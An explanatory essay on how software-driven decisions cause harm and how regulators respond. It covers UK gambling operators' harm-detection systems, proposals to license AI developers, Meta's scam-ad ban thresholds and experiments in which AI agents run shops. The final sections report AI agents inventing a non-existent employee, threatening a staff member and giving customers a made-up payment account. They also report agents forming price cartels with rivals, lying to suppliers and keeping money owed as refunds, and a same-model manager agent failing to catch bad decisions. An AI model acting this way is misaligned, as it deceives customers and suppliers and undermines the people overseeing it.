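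An operator's software can identify compulsive gamblers because it records every bet and deposit. It builds a profile of each customer and decides who receives which offer, such as a free bet. Suppose a £10 bonus leads an occasional customer to lose an extra £5 and a compulsive one to lose an extra £200. The operator loses £5 on the first bonus and makes £190 on the second, so software that learns from customers' responses will send its offers to the compulsive gambler. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the software's objective is revenue, which enthusiasm and addiction both raise. VIP schemes work similarly but involve staff, and they give the highest spenders larger bonuses, gifts and sometimes a personal account manager.

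### What the licence requires

The customer-interaction condition is meant to counteract this. Operators must have systems that alert staff to signs of harm to customers, and must take stronger action as the signs accumulate. When the signs are strong, the software must act automatically. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) gives the examples of blocking further gambling, blocking deposits, or setting a deposit limit until a member of staff decides what to do next.

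Read literally, the condition also requires the operator to manually review the automated action in every customer's case. Under the guidance, the operator must tell customers about an automated decision that significantly affects them and explain that they can contest it, but a person has to carry out a substantive review only if a customer does. The law firm Harris Hagan lists this clarification among its points for operators.

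This review comes after the decision, like an appeal against a denied insurance claim, but the incentives are different. A patient who appeals wants a payment the insurer would rather not make, whereas a gambler who contests a block wants to go on gambling, which would earn the operator money. Only the prospect of trouble with the Commission gives the reviewer a reason to keep the block. The review can correct false alarms, but it does nothing for people the software should have blocked and didn't, because they have no decision to contest.

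Operators also decide what counts as a strong sign of harm, although the Commission's guidance gives examples. An operator that sets a loose threshold interrupts fewer of its best customers and earns more, whereas a broker that sets a loose trading limit risks its own money. The Commission is now adding a check that depends less on the operator's judgment. *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments* (Dawson, 2026) reported in July that the Commission will phase in assessments of high-spending online customers' finances.

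### The enforcement record

Paddy Power and Betfair, two brands owned by the gambling group Flutter, agreed to pay £2 million after the Commission's 2024 assessment found that their systems had missed early signs of harm. One customer deposited £12,000 in 15 days and another £25,000 in 25 days before anyone contacted them. A session of nearly eight hours, with 300 bets totalling £20,000, prompted no contact. According to ReadWrite's *Paddy Power Betfair must pay £2 million fine after social responsibility failures*, the Commission's enforcement director, John Pierce, criticised "over-reliance on automation". Flutter replied that there was no suggestion that any of these customers had come to harm, and that a new system now makes most checks in real time. The payment was equal to less than two hours of Flutter's worldwide revenue in 2024, which was about $14 billion.

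QuinnBet's failures were more mechanical. One customer placed about 4,800 bets in a day and 7,000 the next without being flagged, according to Racing Post's *QuinnBet to pay £609,000 settlement to the Gambling Commission over regulatory failures*. The second day's total averages one bet every 12 seconds for 24 hours. OBOZ.UA's *Игрок всего за два дня сделал 11 800 ставок*, a Ukrainian account of the same case, reports that when QuinnBet moved to a new technology platform, human error and a faulty software update switched off two deposit limits on some accounts, so 194 customers could deposit more than their limits allowed. One of them deposited eight times his planned monthly limit and lost it all in a day. QuinnBet's later checks found that 177 of the 194 would have failed a financial assessment or needed further restrictions. As at Knight Capital, a sensible limit existed but was not connected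 to the system it was supposed to restrain.

QuinnBet paid £609,104 in August 2026, including £193,118 that the Commission treated as the firm's gain from its failings. The total was just over three times the gain, so a firm that considered only money would be deterred if it expected the Commission to catch about one such failing in three. That detection rate seems optimistic, since regulators find these cases by examining individual accounts, though an operator must also consider its reputation and licence.

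Between December 2023 and November 2024, six websites run by two companies without British licences offered British customers casino games from Evolution, a large supplier to other operators. The Commission considered revoking Evolution's licence, according to Dagens PS's *Evolution riskerade indragen licens*, but settled in July 2026 for £4.75 million and an independent review of the firm's controls. The payment was about 0.3% of the group's adjusted earnings for 2025.

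The Commission suspended the licences of two online betting firms, BresBet and Bet St George, on 1 September 2026, six months after Bet St George entered the British market (Evans, 2026, *GC suspends BresBet and Bet St George licences*). But no operator of Flutter's size appears to have lost its licence. The Commission also continues to reach smaller settlements. L&L Europe agreed in October to pay £900,000 after a review found several failings, including delays in paying customers (Evans, 2026, *Remote operator agrees to pay £900,000 over withdrawal delays*).

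The pattern suggests that the threat to withdraw a licence is most credible against firms the market can easily do without. Closing a large operator would cost the government tax revenue and send many customers elsewhere at once. But the threat may still influence large firms, which tend to admit their failings early and accept outside reviews. The enforcement record can't show how many tightened their controls to avoid a case.

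### A cap on slot stakes

The government has also capped stakes on online slot games in Britain. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2025), the limit has been £5 a spin since 9 April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025. Anyone with an account can check whether a game accepts a £6 stake, but establishing whether an operator responded properly to signs of harm takes an investigation.

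In the earlier example, the £5 cap cuts the £20 player's average loss from £480 to £120 an hour, but the player could still lose £480 by playing for four hours. The government's assessment assumed that money previously staked above the cap would go into smaller stakes, move to other products or disappear, according to an independent review, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2024).

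The table compares two quarters with the same quarters a year earlier, when there was no cap. The 2026 figures come from *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026*, a summary of the Commission's data on the website AlienWP. The last row is calculated from the first and third.

| Measure of online slots | October–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +10% | +12% |
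| Spins | +7% | +7% |
| Active accounts | +5% | +6% |
| Sessions longer than an hour | −16% | −12% |
| Revenue per active account | +5% | +6% |

Long sessions became rarer, so players did not generally make up for smaller stakes by playing for hours. Revenue per session also fell in early 2026, from £4.01 to £3.82. But the average account lost more in total, so people were playing about 11% more sessions each. Some operators had changed how they measure sessions, which could explain part of both the shorter sessions and the larger number of them. Revenue per account is the more reliable measure here because this change would not affect it.

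*UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that revenue from online casino games, including slots, rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026. The government's assessment had assumed that revenue would grow only 2% a year without the cap, to about £5.1 billion. Either the market was already growing much faster than the government thought, or operators replaced the lost stakes with other business.

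None of this proves that the cap failed. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* gives the main sign of success as a fall in the average session loss of people at risk of harm, but the published averages cover everybody. Total revenue could rise while the heaviest losers lost less, if enough occasional players lost a little more. Because the cap varies by age, a fairly good test is possible. Customers aged 24 and 25 are presumably much alike, so comparing their monthly losses before and after May 2025 would show what the lower cap adds. Operators already hold the data, and the Commission could ask for them.

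The Commission's study of earlier limits on slot design, *Assessment of online games design changes*, found that play was less intense after the changes. But it compared only the six months before with the six months after, at a sample of firms and with no control group.

### Can a compulsive gambler consent?

Data protection law also requires consent for profiling and marketing, and this requirement might have protected customers independently of the licence. A man known in court as RTM lost large sums with Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. He argued that the firm had unlawfully tracked him with cookies, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, and that this led him to gamble and lose more. In September 2024 the British data protection regulator reprimanded the firm over its use of cookies, according to Slaughter and May's *Sky Betting case update*.

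In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had deliberately taken steps that indicated consent, and that he wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *RTM v Bonne Terre*). But she held that consent also depended on his actual state of mind or, failing that, on whether his choice was fully autonomous, and that the firm needed adequate evidence of consent. She found that RTM's addiction had impaired his autonomy too much for his consent to be valid.

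The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling on 21 April 2026. The court's summary of its decision, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), explains that the test for consent is objective. A firm must prove that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The customer's actual state of mind is irrelevant, as is any vulnerability that impaired his ability to choose. A firm can see that a customer clicked but not what he was thinking, and the judges gave weight to legal certainty.

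That argument is weaker when the firm has a detailed record of a customer's gambling. Sky Betting and the data protection regulator themselves suggested that a firm's knowledge that somebody was a problem gambler could be relevant to consent, but the court rejected this too. It also decided that the special rules on online gambling do not affect what consent means. The case went back to the High Court. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) points to remarks in the ruling that may leave room for a different argument. On 28 September 2026 the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case, according to its *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026).

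Customers cannot easily enforce the licence either. A Betfair customer sued the firm for failing to stop him gambling, and argued that a breach of its licence conditions made his bets void and entitled him to his money back. He lost, and CaseMine's *Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* describes the resulting rule that such a breach does not void the customer's bets. As long as the Court of Appeal's view of consent stands, compulsive gamblers depend mainly on the Commission to enforce the conditions.

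### Harm, and the sites without a licence

Problem gambling has changed little on the Commission's survey. The share of adults whose answers indicate it was 2.5% in the first edition, then 2.7%, and most recently 2.4%, according to Racing Post's *Are you a man aged 55 or older?*. The article argues that the survey's method inflates the harm, and earlier health surveys did produce notably different figures. The trend is still informative if the bias is constant. Changes of 0.2 or 0.3 points are too small to credit to the stake caps, which also took effect partway through the latest survey's year.

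Operators argue that tighter rules and higher taxes drive customers to unlicensed sites, which have no stake cap and don't check for signs of harm. Customers do have a reason to switch. The duty on online casino games rose from 21% to 40% of operators' takings in April 2026, according to Pound Sterling Live's *UK Gambling Industry Faces Tighter Regulation*. A licensed site now keeps 60p of every pound its customers lose, before its other costs, down from 79p. An unlicensed site that pays no duty keeps the whole pound and can spend some of it on better odds or bigger bonuses. Compulsive gamblers blocked by one licensed firm after another may also find that only unlicensed sites will accept them.

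It is much less clear how many customers have left. PressGiochi's *Se il governo vuole crescita e tutela dei giocatori* (2026) reports a warning from the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, that the tax could push millions towards illegal sites. The council cites a survey of gamblers' worries about the tax, not a count of people who have moved. Licensed slots also grew in the year after the caps, so a large loss of customers is unlikely, at least before the tax increase.

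The Commission is trying to cut off unlicensed sites' money. It has referred over £40 million of suspected criminal funds for freezing since January 2026, according to *Gambling Commission Targets Illegal Operators' Funds* (2026). It can also reach these sites through firms that want a licence, as the Evolution case shows. Illegal casinos need games, and a supplier that values its British business has a reason not to supply them.

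### Proposals to license AI developers

Since 2023 there have been several proposals for similar permits for companies that build powerful AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested the idea to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Microsoft proposed licences for large models and for the data centres that run them. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted an independent body to license companies that deploy sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they test the models first, report incidents and accept audits. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required only dominant platforms to hold licences, and their executives to certify compliance every year. Researchers at OpenAI argued that developers might need a licence even to build the riskiest models, because a model could leak or be stolen before its release. Others would license individual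 practitioners, much as American brokers must register the people who design trading algorithms.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether licensing schemes for AI could work. A licensing authority has to define the activity that needs a licence. That is simple for gambling, since a firm either takes bets from British customers or doesn't. For AI, a common proposal is to cover models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but Guha and colleagues point out that smaller models keep matching the performance of larger ones. A threshold based on the number of users, as in the Warren–Graham bill, would have missed OpenAI before ChatGPT made it famous.

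The authority also needs a standard it can test. A crash test works because engineers know roughly how cars crash, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, so the authority would have to decide which updates are big enough to need a new application. In British gambling regulation, the stake cap is easy to test, but the duty to act on signs of harm lets operators define much of what it requires, and the Commission finds out how well it worked only by going through customers' accounts afterwards. A rule that AI developers must manage serious risks "appropriately" would probably have the same weakness.

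Finally, the authority needs enough skilled staff to assess applications, monitor licensees and withdraw licences. Guha and colleagues doubt that the US government could easily recruit them, and expect the number of models subject to licensing to grow. They also think AI licensing would be especially easy to evade, since a developer could work abroad and software crosses borders more easily than hardware. The Commission's pursuit of unlicensed casinos shows that a regulator can act against evasion, but an AI regulator might find this harder because a developer can give a model away, whereas casinos must take payments from British customers.

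Critics also suspect that large AI companies favour licensing because it would keep smaller rivals out. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $10 million. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, explains how this might happen with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to America's bans on alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal drink. Guha and colleagues cite the pharmaceutical industry, where the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion and competition is limited.

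A rule can be right even if incumbents benefit from it, and drug approval also keeps dangerous drugs off the market. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that licensing has improved the quality of service in some health professions. Exempting small developers would reduce the harm to competition, but it would be a mistake if they could build dangerous models, as Guha and colleagues' own point about smaller models suggests they could. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the models are. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, prior approval might be worth some loss of competition.

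None of these proposals has become federal law. The Warren–Graham bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and in late 2026 a company still doesn't need a federal licence to build or release a general-purpose AI model in the United States. Narrower uses do need approval. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had approved 950 devices that use AI by August 2024. It has begun to let manufacturers describe certain future updates in their original application so they don't have to reapply each time. This doesn't cover using the device on a different group of patients, for whom the software may be less accurate.

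## Scam advertisements on Meta: limits set by the company's own managers

A British online casino can lose its licence if it ignores signs of harm, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, needs no such licence to sell advertisements. Its software chooses which ads people see, and its managers decide how certain the software must be that an advertiser is a fraudster before banning them. Meta earns money from fraudulent ads until it removes them, so the managers who set this threshold gain when it lets ads through.

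### How the auction ranks and prices ads

When Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. *Close Enough?* (2022) lists three things that decide the winner: the advertiser's bid, the probability that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as buying a product, and the ad's quality, which Facebook judges partly by whether people hide it. Facebook calls the combined score "total value", according to *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). The winner pays only the minimum needed to win.

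In a simplified, invented auction, an ad's score is its bid multiplied by the probability of a sale, plus or minus a few cents for quality.

| Advertiser | Bid per sale | Probability of a sale | Bid × probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment scheme | $60 | 0.5% | 30 cents | −3 cents | 27 cents |
| Shoe shop | $20 | 1% | 20 cents | +2 cents | 22 cents |
| Furniture shop | $40 | 0.5% | 20 cents | 0 | 20 cents |

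The fake scheme wins and pays 25 cents, just enough to match the shoe shop's score after the deduction for quality. It can afford a high bid because a single victim may lose thousands of dollars. That loss does not affect the auction unless people recognise the fraud and hide the ad. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when an auction ignores harm to outsiders, the winner can do unlimited damage.

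If Meta banned the scheme, the shoe shop would win the space and pay 18 cents, so the ban would cost Meta 7 cents rather than 25.

### What the internal documents describe

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints a Pulitzer-winning series that Reuters published in late 2025, based on Meta's internal documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos. Ads with clear signs of fraud, a narrower category, brought in about $7 billion a year. Users saw about 15 billion of these a day, so Meta earned roughly an eighth of a cent per showing.

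Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a newer figure. In early 2026 a Meta manager told a London conference that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of 2024 revenue, or $5–7 billion, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That is close to the documents' figure for the narrower category, so the disagreement is mainly about how to count banned goods and merely suspicious ads.

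According to the documents, the software banned an advertiser only if it was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, Meta charged likely scammers more through what it called "penalty bids". In the invented auction, a penalty of 4 cents would cut the fake scheme's score to 23, and the scheme would still win but pay 29 cents instead of 25. A penalty of 6 cents would cut its score to 21, and the shoe shop would win and pay 19. A penalty therefore raises Meta's revenue if the scheme still wins, but protects users at Meta's expense if the scheme loses. Stone said that tests of the real system showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests that Meta did not set the penalties simply to earn as much as possible.

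Meta's managers also limited how much revenue safety staff could give up through enforcement, whereas Knight Capital's trading limit was meant to cap the firm's losses. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million, including revenue lost when it blocked honest ads by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The allowance was less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that ads with a higher legal risk brought in every six months. The team could have removed more than 4% of those ads, because other advertisers would have taken the space. If each ban cost Meta 28% of the ad's price, as in the invented auction, $135 million would have covered the removal of about $480 million of ads.

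The rules were looser for large customers. A small advertiser could collect eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. Some scams didn't violate Meta's policies. When Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples, its staff found that only 23% did.

### When does a ban pay?

A simple calculation, which is not Meta's own formula, illustrates how penalties affect such a threshold. Suppose an advertiser would bring the firm R more in revenue than whoever would otherwise buy the space. If the advertiser is a fraudster, the firm also expects to pay F in penalties. When the software puts the probability of fraud at p, keeping the advertiser earns R − pF on average and banning it earns nothing. A firm that considers only profit therefore bans the advertiser when p exceeds R/F.

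If the revenue R from an advertiser is $950 and the penalty F is $1,000, the firm bans advertisers above a 95% probability of fraud. Raising F to $2,000 lowers the threshold to 47.5%, and raising it to $10,000 lowers it to 9.5%. If F is only $800, the firm makes money even from an advertiser it knows to be a fraudster, so it never bans anyone. With F at $1,000, if the firm charges suspects 5% more and they keep advertising, R rises to $997.50 and the threshold rises to almost 100%.

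Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, revenue from the legally riskier ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. If fines were the only cost of fraud, a firm in that position would ban nobody. Meta did ban advertisers, and it reports removing over 159 million scam ads in 2025 (Meta, 2026). Stone said that users and legitimate advertisers don't want scams on the platform, and the business Meta would lose if scams drove them away is also part of F.

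How a fine is calculated matters as well as its size. A fine for each fraudulent ad counts in full towards F, but a $1 billion settlement adds nothing to F if Meta expects to pay it regardless of what it does about the next advertiser.

A firm may also set a high threshold for an innocent reason, to avoid banning honest advertisers. If banning an honest advertiser costs the firm C in future business, the threshold becomes (R + C)/(F + C). With R at $100 and F at $1,000, it is 10% if C is zero and 95% if C is $17,000. Outsiders therefore can't work out from the 95% rule alone how much Meta thought fraud would cost it. But a firm worried about wrongful bans could ask suspected advertisers to prove who they are, which is a small burden for honest ones.

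Making the firm liable for victims' losses would add those losses to F. The firm would still maximise profit, but its profit would depend on the harm. Parker and colleagues propose penalising the advertisers instead. The auctioneer would audit some of them after their ads had run. If it audited one in ten, it would multiply the penalty by ten, so that the expected cost was the same as if it audited them all. The most harmful advertisers would then do better to stay out of the auction. However, a scammer with a false name and a disposable account can avoid paying, so the platform would need to know who its advertisers are.

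### Compulsory verification in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan has required large platforms to verify the identity of advertisers and whoever pays for their ads since 1 January 2025. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that a platform must also remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice, or it may have to compensate victims jointly with the scammer. The authorities impose fines for each ad.

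According to a further Reuters report on the documents, republished by Carrier Management (2025), about $342 million of Meta's annual advertising revenue in Taiwan before the rule came from ads that broke its own policies on false advertising or banned products. Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad, so fines for 1,900 such ads would have equalled that revenue. They calculated that fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline.

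Taiwan's digital ministry said investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. But the ministry had also started scanning Meta's ads with its own AI and opened a portal where citizens could report fraud. Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, and that figure is probably a better guide to the effect of verification alone.

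Meta's software showed the ads blocked in Taiwan more often to users in other countries. Staff noted that this recovered much of the lost revenue and moved the harm to those countries. The worldwide benefit was therefore smaller than the fall in Taiwan.

Taiwan's fines were far smaller than Meta's staff had feared. The largest, reported by the Taipei Times (2025), was NT$15 million (about $500,000) for failing to disclose who had sponsored ads. It covered 23 cases, at about $22,000 each. Taiwan's fines on Meta for the whole of 2025 came to about $590,000. The threat of a $180,000 fine per ad seems to have influenced Meta more than the fines it received.

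Singapore first tried verifying only selected advertisers. Reports of scam ads on Facebook rose by 12% between June and December 2024, according to *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June* (The Star, 2025). These police figures are an imperfect test of verification because they included unpaid posts, which verification did not cover, as Singapore Law Watch pointed out. Meta then agreed to verify all Facebook advertisers by the end of June 2025. A new code requires Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to verify all advertisers by 31 January 2027, with fines of up to S$1 million, according to *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code* (Chee, 2026).

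Scammers can change their methods as well as their location. In September 2025 Singapore's police ordered Meta to act against ads and accounts that impersonated senior officials. Impersonation scams fell, but scammers then began impersonating people the order did not cover, and the police issued a second order in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta must have facial recognition measures for notable Facebook users in S’pore* (2026).

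Regulators also need their own way of measuring scams. Japan's authorities used Meta's public ad library to judge how common scam ads were. Meta's staff repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found, until the searches returned almost none. Stone said this was not misleading, since the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. The deleted ads did disappear, but a regulator who repeated those searches would overestimate how much the rest of the advertising had improved. Japan did not make verification compulsory.

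### Fines, lawsuits and rules in 2026

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at 2024 levels. According to the documents, it decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although Stone denied that Meta tries to stall regulation. Meta now wants verified advertisers to provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 55% in 2024. It says the rest will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. But 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue was about $16 billion, as much as the disputed estimate for scams and banned goods, so many scam ads could remain if Meta misjudges which businesses are low-risk.

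In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects internet companies from liability for what their advertisers do. TechCentral.ie's *Meta sued over crypto fraud* describes an earlier case in which a judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had helped create the ads. The claims later failed because federal securities law overrode them. The allegation about AI tools is plausible, because when a Reuters reporter placed test ads promising an absurd 10% return a week, Meta's software offered to improve them. More than 20,000 users saw the ads.

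On 22 October 2026 Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. Biometric Update's *Meta faces growing scrutiny over scam ads in US, Europe and Asia* reports that the state is suing under its law against deceptive trade practices, over the gap between Meta's public statements and how its advertising system works. Meta calls the suit unfounded. According to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*, the state wants civil penalties, compensation for consumers and the profits Meta made from the ads. Taking away the profits would remove R as well as add to F.

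The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. The award is 25 times the most that Meta had expected to pay in fines over scam ads, although the case did not concern such ads. If the award survives any appeal, Meta's managers will probably have to raise their estimate of F.

Governments have done less to put direct duties on platforms. The Record reports that an American executive order on fraud in March 2026 concentrated on law enforcement, and that critics said Britain's new fraud strategy gave companies no substantial obligations. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that a bill in Congress would require platforms to verify advertisers. Poland has asked the European Commission to fine Meta €250 million, which is about two weeks' revenue from the ads with clear signs of fraud.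 Making Meta liable for users' scam losses would be a much stronger measure. Its staff calculated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost up to $9.3 billion, more than the yearly revenue the company expected to lose by verifying advertisers everywhere.

### When managers restrain profit

Meta's managers have shown that they can reduce scams when they choose to. In 2024 its Chinese customers bought over $18 billion of ads aimed at users in other countries, and Meta calculated that 19% of that money came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then paused the team's work after what one document called "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive), and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg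 had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. There was no control group, but the share fell when enforcement tightened and rose when it loosened, so coincidence is less likely.

In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from prohibited ads from China. Most of the money came through accounts with special protection from enforcement. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them, and a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total, and first checked that the staff responsible for ad growth didn't object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many accounts.

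Meta pursued the same objective in Taiwan, but the expected fines exceeded the profit, so its managers accepted full verification. In China the victims lived abroad and the local government generally left the advertisers alone, so Meta bore little of the cost. Its managers mostly adjusted how much fraud to accept by changing the ban threshold, the penalty bids and the commissions paid to agencies. Even its October 2024 plan to reduce scams concentrated on countries where it feared regulators would soon act.

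Managers therefore restrain profit seeking when their own firm bears the loss, as Citigroup did, or when a penalty grows with each harmful decision and exceeds what that decision earns. A penalty in one country is not enough if the software can move the harm to another. Meta's 90% target is the best test of whether its managers will go further without such a penalty. Independent researchers could measure scam ads in countries that don't require verification, before and after Meta extends verification there, using searches that Meta's staff can't predict.

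## AI agents that run shops

Since 2025 a few firms have put AI agents in charge of whole businesses, though very small ones, such as vending machines. The agent picks the stock, bargains with suppliers, sets the prices and answers complaints. A landlord who uses rent-setting software can have a person check the one critical decision, each morning's rents, but a shop agent can go wrong in any of its tasks. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses.

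### A month in charge of a fridge

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, had instructions saying that it owned the business, that it should make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office chat system and change the prices at the checkout.

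Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, could not email anyone outside the experiment, so the staff also acted as its wholesaler without telling it. A person therefore handled every order. But the staff still filled a large order for metal cubes that Claudius had priced below cost, presumably because the experiment was meant to test how it would manage by itself.

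The shop lost money, and the cubes caused its steepest loss. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero, though staff could get the same drink for free from a fridge next to the shop. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were about 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost the shop $2 and was priced at $2.50 would sell for about $1.88, a loss of about 12 cents. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The employee had noticed the mistake but could only advise Claudius, not change the price.

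On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but a spending limit or a minimum price would not have prevented it.

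In the other industries, the software usually harmed customers by pursuing its objective too well, but Claudius pursued profit badly and its customers benefited. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, so the objective in an agent's instructions may be a poor guide to what it does.

### Why a checklist helped more than an AI manager

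Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with newer models and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent, Claudius, now had a customer database, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

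Anthropic also gave Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, a manager. This second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One extra full refund cancels the saving from avoiding four 25% discounts on the same item. Cash refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, about 11% of the total, and approved the rest. The two agents also spent hours on some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

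Cash, the manager agent, saw the requests but often failed to recognise the bad ones. Anthropic attributes this to the manager and the shopkeeper running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the bad offers other agents make. If the shopkeeper makes 100 bad offers a month, the reviewer would miss 30 at that rate, but it might miss 80 if it tends to make the same mistakes as the shopkeeper. A second agent on the same model can therefore add much less protection than its error rate on other agents' work would suggest.

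Simple procedures seem to have helped more. Before quoting a price or delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools. Its prices rose and its delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes and thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its AI manager. The effect of the checks is hard to isolate, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period and employees grew tired of haggling.

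People still had to correct the agents. Cash was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January at 65 cents a pound. If the market price had reached 90 cents, the shop would have owed the buyer $100. An employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Claudius also offered a colleague a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until somebody told it that it had no authority to hire. Both corrections depended on colleagues happening to read the chat, and the first also depended on one of them knowing an obscure law.

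The *Wall Street Journal* then tested the system in its newsroom, where nobody had a reason to protect the shop. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the system gave away a PlayStation 5, ordered live fish and lost over $1,000. The headline of the newspaper's own article gives the loss as hundreds of dollars.

### A simulated year with no supervisor

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the business runs for a simulated year and the published score is the average of five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money after 250 days.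 Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or substitute other goods, and customers ask for refunds.

The score is the final bank balance. The instructions stress profit and require the agent to act without waiting for user input, so the test has no human checkpoint.

Scores rose quickly. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, according to Inc., compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, published in August, reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. Several models competed with one another in that run, so its balance may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

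### Price pacts, invented quotes and missing refunds

Andon Labs also read the agents' messages. The table compares what it reported for four Anthropic models in 2026.

| Model | Reported | Price agreements with rivals | False claims to suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel | Yes | Promised one and kept the money |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Yes, but less often | Largely stopped | No false promises reported |
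| Claude Fable 5 | June | Yes | Yes | Nothing reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes, and broke 11 agreements | Yes | Ignored complaints that called for one |

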